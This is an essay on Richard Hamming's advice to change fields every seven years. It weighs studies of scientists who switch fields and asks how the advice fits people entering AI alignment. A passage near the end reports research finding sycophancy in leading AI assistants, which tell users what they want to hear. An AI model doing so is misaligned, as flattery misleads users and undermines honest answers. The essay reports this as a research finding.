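# Hamming's advice to change research fields every seven years, and what it means for people moving into AI alignment

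## What did Hamming advise, and why?

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician and an early specialist in computing. He ran the computing machines at Los Alamos at the end of the Second World War, worked for thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, from 1976. He is best known for his work on error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiving machine can find and repair mistakes. In 1986 he advised scientists to make a significant change of field about every seven years. This seven-year rule interests physicists, mathematicians and engineers who are considering a move into AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Hamming did not have this move in mind, and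 his reasons for the rule apply to some people much more than to others.

In *You And Your Research*, a talk to some 200 people at Bell Communications Research in New Jersey, Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He gave the seven-year rule in the discussion afterwards. He had described Walter Brattain, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, promising almost in tears that the prize would not change him. Within a few weeks, by Hamming's account, Brattain could only work on great problems. A listener asked whether this was a broader problem of fame, and what one could do about it. Hamming offered the rule in response, so it began as a remedy for people who had already succeeded.

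### What the rule asks for

Hamming told the questioner to "make a significant, if not complete, shift in your field" around every seven years. He said he was serious, and that if he could, he would make the change a condition of doing research and give management the right to compel anyone who had not moved after ten years. He conceded that nobody could get away with such a rule.

He also said the new area should be "something nearby". He ruled out going from music to theoretical physics to English literature, and said he meant that people should shift areas within their field. Hamming used "field" in two senses, since people are to shift their field and also stay inside it. His own examples fit the narrower sense, in which a nearby move is to an area where much of one's earlier skill still applies. *Hamming's talk*, a reader's summary posted online, takes him to mean that the new field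 should be close scientifically but will be a separate world socially. The social point is an interpretation, but a fair one, because Hamming expected people who moved to lose standing.

### Four reasons

Hamming ran his reasons together in a few minutes of speech. The simplest is that people get tired and run out of original ideas in one field. If so, this applies to anyone, famous or not. But Hamming didn't say how researchers could tell that they had run out of ideas, or why it would happen after seven years rather than four or fifteen.

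He also thought that starting over lets scientists work on small problems again. He had said in the talk that great scientists stop planting the little acorns from which oak trees grow, because they want to get the big thing right off. Someone who enters a new field has to "start over as a baby", with no reputation to live up to, and can take up a small question that may turn into a large one. Because this argument depends on the loss of status, it is strong for a prizewinner and weak for a doctoral student, who has only small problems to begin with.

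Another of Hamming's reasons is that older researchers keep using a technique that was right when they took it up, even after the world has changed. How much this matters depends on how fast the subject is changing, which has little to do with how long any one person has been in it. This is also the easiest of his reasons to address without changing fields, because a researcher could learn the new technique.

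Last, a new field gives new viewpoints, and Hamming wanted people to seek them before they had used up the old ones. That means leaving a field while their work is still going well. He admitted that this takes courage, since the person has to say "I will give up my great reputation".

None of this explains why Hamming chose seven years. He offered no calculation for the number, and his phrase "somewhere around" suggests he did not think of it as exact.

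### His own moves, Shannon's, and the Institute

Hamming's first example was himself. He had gone from numerical analysis (methods for getting approximate numerical answers to mathematical problems) to hardware, to software, "and so on, periodically". He gave no dates. All three areas belong to computing, and what he knew in one was useful in the next, so these were moves between nearby fields. He did not choose them all freely. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, the book based on his Naval Postgraduate School course, Hamming (1997) recalled being the only person around him at Bell Labs who seemed to have a firm grasp of computing. The job forced him to learn numerical analysis, computers and a good part of the physical sciences. He told the 1986 audience that the war had similarly made his generation learn things they did not want to learn but could later exploit.

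The clearest example is error-correcting codes. His 1950 paper on them opened a new area of research. Once the theory was well under way, Hamming told himself to stop reading papers on it and ignore the subject completely, because otherwise he would coast. He later returned to it as a teacher, publishing a textbook on coding and information theory in 1980. Leaving also had a drawback. In the 1997 book he mentions a friend who doubted, behind his back, that Hamming understood error-correcting codes, and admits the friend was probably right.

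Hamming followed his own advice to change fields regularly, but a remark in the book's chapter on creativity suggests that this did not prevent the decline it was meant to prevent. He writes that, in the late 1970s, the achievements Bell Labs valued from his career all came from his first fifteen years there. The company listed nothing from his second fifteen with which he was very closely associated. Hamming attributed this to age, since people in his areas generally do their great work when young. He may be right, and one employer's list is a crude measure. Perhaps he would have done even worse if he had stayed with codes.

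Hamming's example of someone who went wrong was Claude Shannon, with whom he had shared an office. Shannon created information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message carries and how reliably a channel can transmit it. "After information theory, what do you do for an encore?" Hamming asked in the talk, and in the discussion he said that Shannon had ruined himself. When Shannon left Bell Labs, Hamming said that Shannon's scientific career was over. Friends objected that Shannon was as smart as ever, and Hamming agreed but still believed his career was over.

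Shannon is a strange example to use in support of changing fields. Hamming says that after such a triumph no ordinary problem seemed big enough to Shannon, which is the point about acorns. He does not say that Shannon went stale by elaborating information theory. Shannon had also changed fields before, moving from switching circuits to cryptography to information theory. The writer Gwern, who annotated an online edition of the transcript, accepts the verdict on Shannon but explains it differently. He argues that Shannon did his best work when he had to publish, and that a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left him free not to. If he is right, a new field would not have helped Shannon. Hamming later said much the same of himself as he had said of Shannon. According to the biography in a booklet edition of *You and Your Research*, he knew when he left Bell Labs that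 his research career had ended.

Hamming reserved his harshest criticism for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gives eminent scholars permanent posts with no teaching. He thought it had "ruined more good scientists than any institution has created", because their work was superb before they arrived and only good afterwards. In a 1995 lecture that Gwern quotes, Hamming tied this more closely to the rule by saying that most of them went on elaborating the problem that had made them famous, and rarely changed. His exception was the mathematician John von Neumann, who travelled widely and took up new ideas. Gwern also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who had watched the same people in the 1940s and thought just as badly of the place. Feynman blamed isolation rather than staying with the same problem. With no students asking questions and no contact with experimenters,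 people who ran out of ideas had nothing to get them started again.

### What the 1997 book adds

The closing chapter of *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* has the same title as the 1986 talk and retells much of it, so readers can easily confuse the two. The chapter does not contain the seven-year rule. Farnam Street's *You and Your Research*, a popular web page, prints the chapter followed by the 1986 questions and answers, all under the date 7 March 1986, so anyone reading it there would assume that the rule and the chapter are from the same text. The booklet edition puts the talk's date on the chapter and omits the questions and answers.

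The rule is also missing from the book's chapters on creativity and on experts, where one would most expect it. In the closing chapter Hamming repeated his account of the problem (the curse of fame, the acorns, the Institute) but not the rule. He also kept his remarks on compound interest from the 1986 talk and added a comparison with a drunken sailor. Both favour steady work in one direction. The rule was an answer given on the spot, and it has a smaller place in his considered advice than its fame suggests, though its omission doesn't show that he changed his mind.

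These chapters do explain some of his reasons more fully. In the chapter on experts, Hamming warns that whatever made people successful is likely to be counterproductive when they apply it later. He draws progress as a curve. The people who sensed its direction in 1935 became his bosses, but the curve turned almost at right angles when computers arrived. His bosses had succeeded with pen-and-paper analysis when computing was a job for high-school graduates with desk calculators, and they regarded the computer as beneath a real mathematician. He saw the same thing happen among programmers. Those who wrote raw binary code opposed symbolic languages and then FORTRAN, an early high-level programming language, and most of them gradually dropped out of the field.

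He advises future experts, though, to keep up with their own field and stay out of the next generation's way. He himself refused to take part in decisions about which computers to buy. The chapter is good evidence that Hamming worried about experts' techniques becoming obsolete, but weaker evidence that he thought changing fields was the only remedy.

He also claims there that most great innovations come from outside the field. Carbon dating came to archaeology from physics. The first automatic telephone, as far as he could make out, came from an undertaker who thought the telephone company was treating him unfairly. Einstein was working in a patent office when he published his famous papers of 1905, although he was a trained physicist and so an outsider only in his employment. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that many outsiders innovate. Hamming recognized this, writing that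 there are a large number of "genuine crackpots" outside any field, and that an expert who goes looking for the rare one with the right idea will probably waste a career on it. *Learning to Learn*, Hamming's slides for the same course, includes a reminder that sometimes the experts are right and the people with the new ideas are wrong.

The chapter on creativity better supports nearby moves, because its examples are of people applying a known tool in a nearby field. Hamming once applied least squares, a standard way of fitting a curve to data, to a problem in magnetics, and thought the result too slight to publish. A physicist friend told him to sign the paper. The friend's own most requested article had only applied ordinary circuit analysis to solid-state physics. Hamming concluded that the initial psychological distance between two things nobody had connected may be what counts, however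 easy the connection is to make afterwards.

Hamming also writes in the book that many people claim about half of the technical knowledge students learn is obsolete in fifteen years, though he gives no data for this. He gives the example of teaching himself about vacuum tubes at Bell Labs and soon doing computations for the transistor, which replaced them. Taken at face value, the figure does not produce a seven-year rule. If knowledge decays at a steady rate with a half-life of fifteen years, the share still current after seven years is 2^(−7/15), or about 72 per cent, and after ten years it is 63 per cent. Hamming's remedy is to concentrate on fundamentals, which have lasted and from which one can derive the rest, and to develop the ability to learn new fields as they arise.

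### How good is his evidence?

Hamming got his ideas by reading biographies, questioning colleagues and closely watching able people, starting with Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe at Los Alamos, whom he envied. He chose the cases himself. He wanted to know what separated "those who do and those who might have done", and he thought that several Bell Labs mathematicians had produced less than he had despite having more ability. But these comparisons were about drive, commitment and the choice of problem. His evidence on changing fields was limited to his own career, Shannon's, the Institute for Advanced Study and some unnamed "old fellows".

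Hamming acknowledged that he had "a biased sample" on at least one question. He told the 1986 audience that the struggle to do first-class work is worth it, but admitted that he had never dared to ask people who had not done great work how they felt. In the book, he argues that studying successes is more efficient because there are so many ways of being wrong and so few of being right, and that those who do so will know how to succeed when their turn comes. He adds that he also tried to look for counter-evidence, and gave up some of his theories when he found it.

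The defence is reasonable for someone learning a craft. A young mathematician can learn how to write good proofs by reading them. It works less well for deciding which habits of successful people made them successful. If every great scientist Hamming studied had changed fields, but just as many forgotten scientists had too, changing fields would not explain the great scientists' success, and Hamming could not have found that out without looking at the forgotten ones. Testing the rule requires looking at people who moved and failed and people who stayed and flourished, as well as the two groups Hamming talks about. When a questioner pressed him on the luck in his own career, he replied, "I don't know the alternate branches," which comes close to making the same point.

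The decline that the rule is meant to cure may also be partly a statistical effect. Gwern asks how much of the Institute's apparent effect is just regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one when chance played some part in the first. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality of a scientist's work in any decade is the sum of lasting ability and luck, and that the two vary equally from person to person. An institute that hires people whose last decade was three standard deviations above the average should then expect their next decade to be about one and a half above it. Their work would decline even if the institute, fame and staying in one field did no harm. Gwern raises this only about the Institute, but prizes also select people for exceptional past work, so the same reasoning applies to Brattain and Shannon.

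How much of the decline regression to the mean explains depends on how much luck there is in great work. Hamming spent a good part of the talk arguing that luck is not the main thing, because people like Einstein and Shannon did important work again and again. If he was right, regression explains only a little of the decline, and the rest has another cause. But he granted "a fair element of luck", and the larger that element is, the less of the decline a change of field could prevent. Comparing the same people before and after a move can't settle the question. That would require comparing scientists who took a post at the Institute with equally eminent ones who turned it down, as Feynman did, and scientists who changed fields with similar ones who stayed.

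## Do scientists who change fields do better work?

Publication databases now let researchers make comparisons like these for millions of scientists. Each group of researchers measured changes of field differently, and most also measured success differently, which helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. A new paper usually has less impact the further it is from its author's earlier work. Yet physicists whose work changed more over their careers also gained more citations, and scientists who switch topics more tend to write more disruptive papers.

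### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, analysed about 26 million scientific papers. They wanted to know how far each author had pivoted, meaning how much a new paper differed from the same person's earlier work, and they judged this by the journals that the papers cited. Let **a** list how often the new paper cites each journal, and let **b** do the same for the author's earlier papers. Then:

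pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if they cite none of those journals. An author who used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of those and a new one equally, scores 0.5.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the most cited 5 per cent in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent reached that level, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. They found this pivot penalty in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

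Perhaps people pivot when their old work is going badly, in which case the move doesn't cause the weaker work that follows. Hill and colleagues addressed this by looking at outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from many fields to one urgent subject. COVID papers did well on average, but the further scientists had moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. There was also a penalty when events pushed researchers out of an existing area. This is better evidence that distance itself causes difficulty, though scientists still chose whether to work on COVID. Writing a paper on a new subject during an emergency is also different from planning to spend seven years on it.

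In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the working paper, the evaluator praised the data but thought the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and questioned measuring pivots by the journals a researcher cites rather than by field. This choice matters because a researcher can start citing different journals without changing subject, or change subject while still citing general journals such as *Nature*.

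The study supports Hamming's advice to choose "something nearby", since the penalty grows the further researchers move. But the papers that did best came from people who had hardly moved, so the study doesn't support his advice to change fields.

### Physicists who changed direction

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They used papers from the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009, which carry codes for 67 areas of physics. For each of 14,726 physicists with at least sixteen papers, they compared the mix of areas in the first eight papers with the mix in the last eight, using the same kind of formula as Hill and colleagues. They then checked whether the later papers received more citations, on average, within two years of publication, adjusting for the average number received by papers from the same year.

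The researchers grouped physicists by how much they had changed direction. Groups that had changed more had a larger share of members whose impact had risen. The correlation was 0.78, or 0.92 when the researchers compared neighbouring runs of eight papers instead of the two ends of a career. The average gain also grew with the distance moved. The result held after adjusting for each field's citation rate, so moving into heavily cited fields did not explain it. People who moved further did not publish more slowly, once the researchers allowed for how many papers each person had written.

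These correlations are less impressive than they sound. Yu and colleagues sorted the physicists into about twenty groups by how much they had changed, then correlated the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between people. The correlation between individuals could be weak even though the one between groups is 0.92, so a physicist can't use it to predict how a move would affect her own citations.

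The main explanation for the trend is that the two studies measure different things. Hill and colleagues scored each paper against its author's earlier work, whereas Yu and colleagues compared two blocks of eight papers. Suppose a physicist's papers in her old area receive an average number of citations, scored as 1.0, and her first eight papers in a new area score 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The first is a large pivot and does badly, but the later ones do well and are smaller pivots, because her earlier work now includes the new area. The eight average 1.1, so Yu and colleagues would record an improvement even though her citations fell at first.

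Yu and colleagues inferred that large changes in physicists' research probably happen gradually, because change across a whole career correlated at over 0.99 with a person's average change between neighbouring runs of papers. Some of this correlation is automatic, since the two measures are identical for anyone with exactly sixteen papers. But if they are right, a physicist could end up working on something far from her original research without any one paper being a large pivot. Hamming's own path through computing looks more like this than like a single large change.

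The sample also limits how far the result applies. Yu and colleagues studied moves between areas of physics, and even someone who makes a complete change on their scale still publishes in physics journals. Most of these moves are the kind of shift within a field that Hamming recommended. A physicist who left for biology and stopped publishing in those journals would have no later papers in the comparison.

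### What Fields medallists did next

Hamming was asked what fame does to scientists, which neither study examines. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) tested the effect of fame using the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, which goes to people aged 40 or under. They compared medallists with "similarly brilliant contenders" who had not won. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists' output fell behind.

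Hamming's anecdotes about prizewinners had no comparison group like this one. If the medallists' output had fallen only because an exceptional run of luck had ended, the contenders' output should have fallen similarly. The match may not be perfect, because the medal is awarded for the quality of a mathematician's results, and contenders who published at similar rates may not have produced equally good results. Still, this is much better evidence than Hamming had that winning a prize changes what people do.

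Hamming expected prize winners to keep developing the work that made them famous, or to hold out for a big enough problem. Borjas and Doran found that the medallists instead began taking up subjects unrelated to their earlier work. Papers on unfamiliar subjects take longer to prepare, and according to *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, this experimentation accounts for about half of the fall in output. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from medallists doing roughly what Hamming advised.

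Hamming could fairly reply that he never cared about the number of papers. A medallist who publishes less while learning a new subject may be starting on the small problems that Hamming hoped would grow into important work. Changing fields lowers output, but the drop doesn't show whether the new work was worth doing. The half of the decline that isn't explained by changing fields must have another cause, and a change of subject might do nothing for it.

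The division into halves is also less certain than the comparison between winners and contenders, because the medallists chose whether to change subject, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who stayed. Borjas and Doran also caution that other prizes may have different effects, because the Fields Medal comes so early in a career. Brattain, by contrast, was 54 when he shared the Nobel Prize.

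### Disruption and career stage

The best evidence for Hamming comes from Yang (2025), *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, which used a different measure of success: whether papers were disruptive. It examined 27.6 million papers by 1.4 million scientists from 1950 to 2020. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, Yang found that papers were 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive for each standard deviation of extra topic switching. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average scientist and one who switches topics more than five-sixths of their colleagues do. The 39 per cent is a relative increase, so if 20 per cent of papers were disruptive to begin with, the figure would rise to about 28 per cent.

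A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it instead of the work it built on. The standard index is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. The index is a closer measure than a citation count of the great work Hamming had in mind, but it may unfairly favor newcomers. Someone who doesn't know a field's standard literature may cite obscure papers that nobody else later cites, which would raise the score without making the work more original.

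In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), Zeng, Shen and colleagues linked each scientist's papers by shared references and treated each cluster as a topic. They measured how likely a scientist was to change topic from one paper to the next. Scientists who switched often in the first twelve years of their careers tended to have low overall productivity, while those who switched often later tended to have high productivity. At every stage, though, those who switched more had fewer citations per paper.

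The difference between early and late careers fits Hamming's concern with established scientists, but it may have another cause. A senior professor with a large group can publish a lot on many topics at once because students do much of the work, while a junior researcher may switch because a contract has ended.

These results are also compatible with the gains that Yu and colleagues found. A physicist who writes eight papers on one topic and then eight on another has changed direction completely, but has switched topics only once in fifteen opportunities. If she alternated between the two topics throughout, she would switch every time without changing her overall direction. Yu and colleagues found no correlation in their data between change of direction and frequency of switching. Hamming's rule calls for one substantial move every several years, which is much closer to the first pattern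 than the second, so the low citations of frequent switchers are not strong evidence against it.

Yang's result can be consistent with the lower citations. The inventory also describes a study of 29 million articles in which highly disruptive papers became less likely over time to attract many citations. Switching could therefore make a scientist's work both more original and less cited. However, Zeng and colleagues found scientists switching more often than they used to, while Yang's switching scores fell over time. The measures differ so much that relying heavily on either would be unwise.

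### Who is missing from the records

Except where Hill and colleagues used outside events, these studies mostly compare people who chose to move with people who chose to stay. In *The impact of switching research fields*, a *Physics Today* article on the work by Yu and colleagues, Berkowitz (2021) reports Zeng's question of whether scientists move because they already have an exciting idea for the new field or move first and then look for one. If they already have the idea, their success is weak evidence of how someone would do after changing fields because seven years were up.

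Regression to the mean can also make moving look good. Physicists whose papers attract little notice may be more likely to change fields. If some of them were just unlucky early on, their citations would tend to recover even if they stayed. Yu and colleagues compared later citations with earlier ones, so they would then see improvement among the movers even if moving did nothing. They acknowledge that they can't tell what causes the gain, though they think people probably bring useful expertise with them.

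They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out failures. It covers about 7 per cent of the roughly 200,000 authors in the database. Most of the rest presumably wrote too few papers, but they include anyone who tried a new area and never established themselves. Hill and colleagues' study has a milder version of the same problem. They found that larger pivots had lower publication success rates, and unpublished papers can't be counted among the poorly cited ones. The true penalty may therefore be larger than the citations suggest.

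Data on doctoral applicants include some of the people who drop out. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that PhD applicants who try to change discipline are less likely to get in. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. If departments hold switchers to a higher standard, the ones they admit should be unusually good, so their lower graduation rate is stronger evidence that switching makes a PhD harder to finish. However, some of those who didn't graduate may have left for something better.

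These applicants had little reputation to lose, so lost status can't fully explain the pivot penalty. But connections seem to matter even at this stage. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline. This evidence is only suggestive, because a student who can get such a letter may already have done relevant work.

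Citations are a poor guide to importance. Berkowitz quotes Harry Miley, a physicist who monitors nuclear explosions, saying that one old paper on dark matter "drove my citations wild", although he thinks his current work does more for society. An unknown newcomer may also get fewer citations for work of the same quality. Hamming wanted people who change fields to accept a loss of standing, so a study that judges their work by citations will partly measure that loss.

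### Is there anything special about seven years?

None of these studies supports Hamming's figure of seven years. Hill and colleagues compared moves of different distances, and Yu and colleagues divided careers by counting papers. Zeng and colleagues used a twelve-year line to separate early careers from later ones, not to measure how long scientists should stay in one field. Testing Hamming's figure would require comparing similar scientists who moved after, say, four, seven and twelve years.

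Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, come closest to answering this question. They surveyed 270 life scientists about how they had divided their time between topics during their doctoral and postdoctoral training, and followed their publications for fifteen years after the PhD. Later work was most novel among those who had spent a moderate amount of time on their first topic, and less novel among those who had spent very little or a lot. This supports the idea of building up some knowledge before moving. But the study covers trainees in one branch of science, whereas Hamming was answering a question about famous people.

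Studies of ageing partially support Hamming's belief that people run out of original ideas. Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age* describes an analysis of more than 12.5 million scientists. Older scientists made more new combinations of existing ideas but were less likely to displace old ones. Lingfei Wu, one of the study's researchers, attributed this to older scientists building on their own earlier work, which is close to Hamming's complaint about the Institute for Advanced Study. But the change seems slow. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that the average age of the work a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of their career, or about seven months over seven years.

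## How well does the rule fit people who move into alignment?

Writers on alignment often mention Hamming, but they seem to say almost nothing about the seven-year rule. They cite his talk for his habit of asking scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. That question can also persuade someone to change fields, but the reason for moving is different, and so is the advice about what to do afterwards.

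### What alignment writers took from Hamming

*Hamming Questions*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, gives Hamming's original question alongside prompts from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, about the biggest problems in people's own lives. *Research Hamming Questions* turns the original into an exercise. Readers set a timer for at least two minutes and list the most important problems in their field. Then they imagine that the field has reached perfection and list the main barriers to getting there from the present.

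A commenter on *The Hamming Question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that rereading it had prompted them to question the practice of telling people who care about AI safety to go into research that makes AI more capable, unless they are very junior. The comment is about which problem to choose, not how long to stay with it.

*A Reflection on Richard Hamming's "You and Your Research"*, a post about research in general, comes closer to discussing a change of field. Its writer plans to compare their own work with the main opportunities in the field and change direction if the two don't match. Hamming offered the seven-year rule as a remedy for what early fame does to scientists, but the writer thinks his remarks on that problem may not be relevant to people who haven't yet made a name for themselves.

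Someone who moves into alignment because it is the most important problem has a reason to stay for as long as that remains true, but under the seven-year rule they would leave anyway. Asking which problem is most important also doesn't imply that everyone should move to it. If many people already work on a field's biggest problem, one more person may achieve less there than on a smaller problem that suits them unusually well. So it matters how much of a person's skill would carry over, which also determines whether the new field is nearby in Hamming's sense.

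### How near is alignment?

How far someone moves from their old field depends on which part of alignment they enter. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with experienced researchers for about twelve weeks, offers tracks that include experiments on AI models, the mathematics of agency, and the security of the computers that run AI.

For physicists, the nearest work is probably the theory of neural networks. A physicist who studies how the large-scale behaviour of a material arises from many simple interacting parts can ask the same question about a trained network. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, used ideas from the physics of disordered magnets to help invent the neural network. In alignment, these methods are useful for interpretability, which is research on what happens inside a model. Physicists with other skills work on other problems. MATS's *Advance your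 career in AI alignment & security* describes Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics and works on ways to verify how AI is developed and used, so that countries could check whether others are complying with an agreement.

Mathematicians can bring skill in proof and probability, and the habit of making vague ideas precise. These are useful in theoretical work on agents and in singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn. But mathematicians may choose a problem just because they like the mathematics. Thomas Larsen, a former fellow, told MATS that without the fellowship he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked maths and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.

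Software engineers may have the least to relearn, because experiments on models and research on AI control both need reliable code. AI control aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Hardware and security engineers can help protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft.

An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data supports these distinctions. Mentors in interpretability gave most weight to applicants' mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. For its summer 2026 experimental track, MATS also put a number on distance. It scored applicants by the formula

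score = 0.50 × *m* × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

where *m* is 1 if the applicant's research experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose a physicist's research skills merit 8 out of 10. They add 4.0 points to her total if her experience is directly relevant, 3.4 if it is adjacent and 2.4 if it is distant. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical score, and so only 7 per cent of the total, compared with 17.5 per cent for machine-learning engineering. A pure mathematician would therefore face a much longer move into this track than into theory.

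These weights reflect the programme's expectations and are not evidence that people from distant fields do worse work. Across three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors rated them. Such weak prediction is partly to be expected because only people who were admitted received ratings, but it is still a reason not to treat the formula as a measure of ability.

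### Are these the people Hamming had in mind?

Most entrants aren't famous scientists. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed fellows from early cohorts and found that 40 per cent of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a PhD. MATS attracts some senior researchers, technical leads and policymakers, but Hamming's argument about fame has little bearing on the rest.

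Established scientists who move into alignment face the loss of standing Hamming described, and the loss may have been greater than in an ordinary change of field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety research has since gained ground, so people who move now should lose less standing.

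Figures from MATS on what happens to entrants are encouraging, but hard to interpret because they don't separate career-switchers from people who already worked on AI. MATS took 631 people between its start in late 2021 and late 2026, and reports that 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had earlier put the share at about 80 per cent, when it had trained 446 fellows. MATS also says that fellows don't need experience in machine learning, and that many successful ones came from mathematics, physics and other analytical subjects.

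They also leave out almost everyone who tried to enter. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme and about 120, roughly one in eighteen, received offers. Those who got in were unusually promising, and many might have found alignment jobs without the fellowship. In a survey of 123 former fellows, the most commonly reported gains were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). People who had done well were probably more likely to reply. The value they put on contacts fits the finding that PhD applicants changing discipline fared much better with a recommendation from someone in the new discipline.

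### From the Institute for Advanced Study to the Alignment Research Center

In December 2025 a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study decided to leave for a full-time job at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. His long account of the move doesn't mention Hamming. He wrote it partly to persuade other academics to apply to ARC, so he had a reason to make the story end well, but he is candid about how badly much of the move went.

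He had become convinced in 2023 that AI would overtake people within his working life and leave physicists with little to do. A friend at ARC gave him a long reading list, and he spent a week there. The researchers were trying to explain mathematically why a trained network predicts text so well, hoping to learn whether it does so for the right reasons. His own task was to approximate the permanent of a random matrix, which resembles the determinant but is much harder to compute. He couldn't explain how this related to AI safety, even after asking the staff. He understood it when ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, explained it, but not for long after Christiano left the room.

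He went back east and took the job at the Institute. In 2024 he spent more time thinking about neural networks than about physics, and worked with a group at Princeton that studies them theoretically. He tried to work on something close to alignment while still writing papers that academics would recognize. By his own judgement, academics didn't much like the papers, and the papers were no use for alignment. He had chosen topics partway between two things he thought he should do, without a plan for how the results would help with either. He did learn some machine-learning theory that nobody at ARC had formal training in.

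The physicist's understanding improved in the summer of 2025, when he spent ten weeks at ARC. He half expected the plan to be hopeless, which would have let him go back to physics with a clear conscience. Then a car hit Christiano, and the others had to work without him. They wrote down a central principle and tested it against counterexamples, and by the end of the summer several of them could explain the plan to outsiders. Some of the physicist's confusion in 2023 had therefore come from the state of the research rather than from his being new to it. In a young field, most of the explanation may be in one person's head, so a newcomer may not have the kind of textbook that someone moving between established areas of physics can usually find.

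ARC offered him a full-time job, and he proposed to fly between ARC and the Institute for a couple of years, but the arrangement lasted only one semester. He still didn't understand the whole plan, so he needed the discussions he was missing in Berkeley. At the Institute, he found himself thinking about ARC while having lunch with physicists he had admired for years.

His reasons for leaving were mostly different from the ones Hamming gave for changing fields. He wasn't coasting on a famous result, and he doesn't describe running out of ideas in physics. He loved the Institute, which Hamming thought ruined good scientists. But he moved to technically similar work. He still uses tensor networks, which represent very large arrays of numbers as connected smaller ones, and the replica trick, a method from statistical physics for averaging over random systems. He asked for a clause in his contract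 stating that he was joining as a physicist. He also left while his career was going well, as Hamming recommended. It is too early to know whether his work at ARC will succeed, and people whose moves failed have less reason to write about them.

### Is there a reasonable attack?

Hamming told the 1986 audience that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would be enormously valuable, but he didn't count them as important because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. By this standard, the harm that misaligned AI could do isn't enough alone to make alignment an important problem for a scientist.

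Some parts of alignment clearly pass Hamming's test, because researchers can run a model, change how they train it and measure the result. MATS features work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. They found it in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task, and looked for a cause in the human judgements used for training. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The problem is small, can be studied with a clear method and bears on a much larger problem, so it is close to what Hamming meant by an acorn.

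It is less clear that anyone has a reasonable attack on the hardest part, which is getting systems that are much more capable than people to reliably pursue what their developers intend. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells newcomers that most people don't do real alignment research, that those who do work in very different ways, and that "You'll be forging your own path." If this is right, a career-switcher may find plenty of tractable problems without getting any closer to the central one. Those who work on the tractable problems can reply that nobody knows in advance which small problems will lead to important results. Hamming's test doesn't settle this, because both sides can agree that a problem needs an attack and still disagree about whether solving the smaller problems counts as an attack on the central one.

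The physicist's estimate for ARC shows how hard the judgement is. Early in his 2025 visit he listed the steps the plan required, guessed the chance of each given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the guesses. He got 8.5 per cent, roughly what six steps with a two-thirds chance each would give. He asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude. He wanted to give up until another visitor pointed out that an 8.5 per cent chance of protecting everyone from rogue AI would be a very big deal.

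The visitor's argument relies on the size of the consequences, which Hamming said not to rely on. A better answer to Hamming is that the physicist could list the steps, which nobody can do for antigravity. Even then, 8.5 per cent is the chance that the whole plan works, not the difference one more researcher makes. If the physicist raised it to 8.6 per cent by joining, he would add a tenth of a percentage point. That might still be worth a career, but the argument for it depends on expected value and goes beyond Hamming's test.

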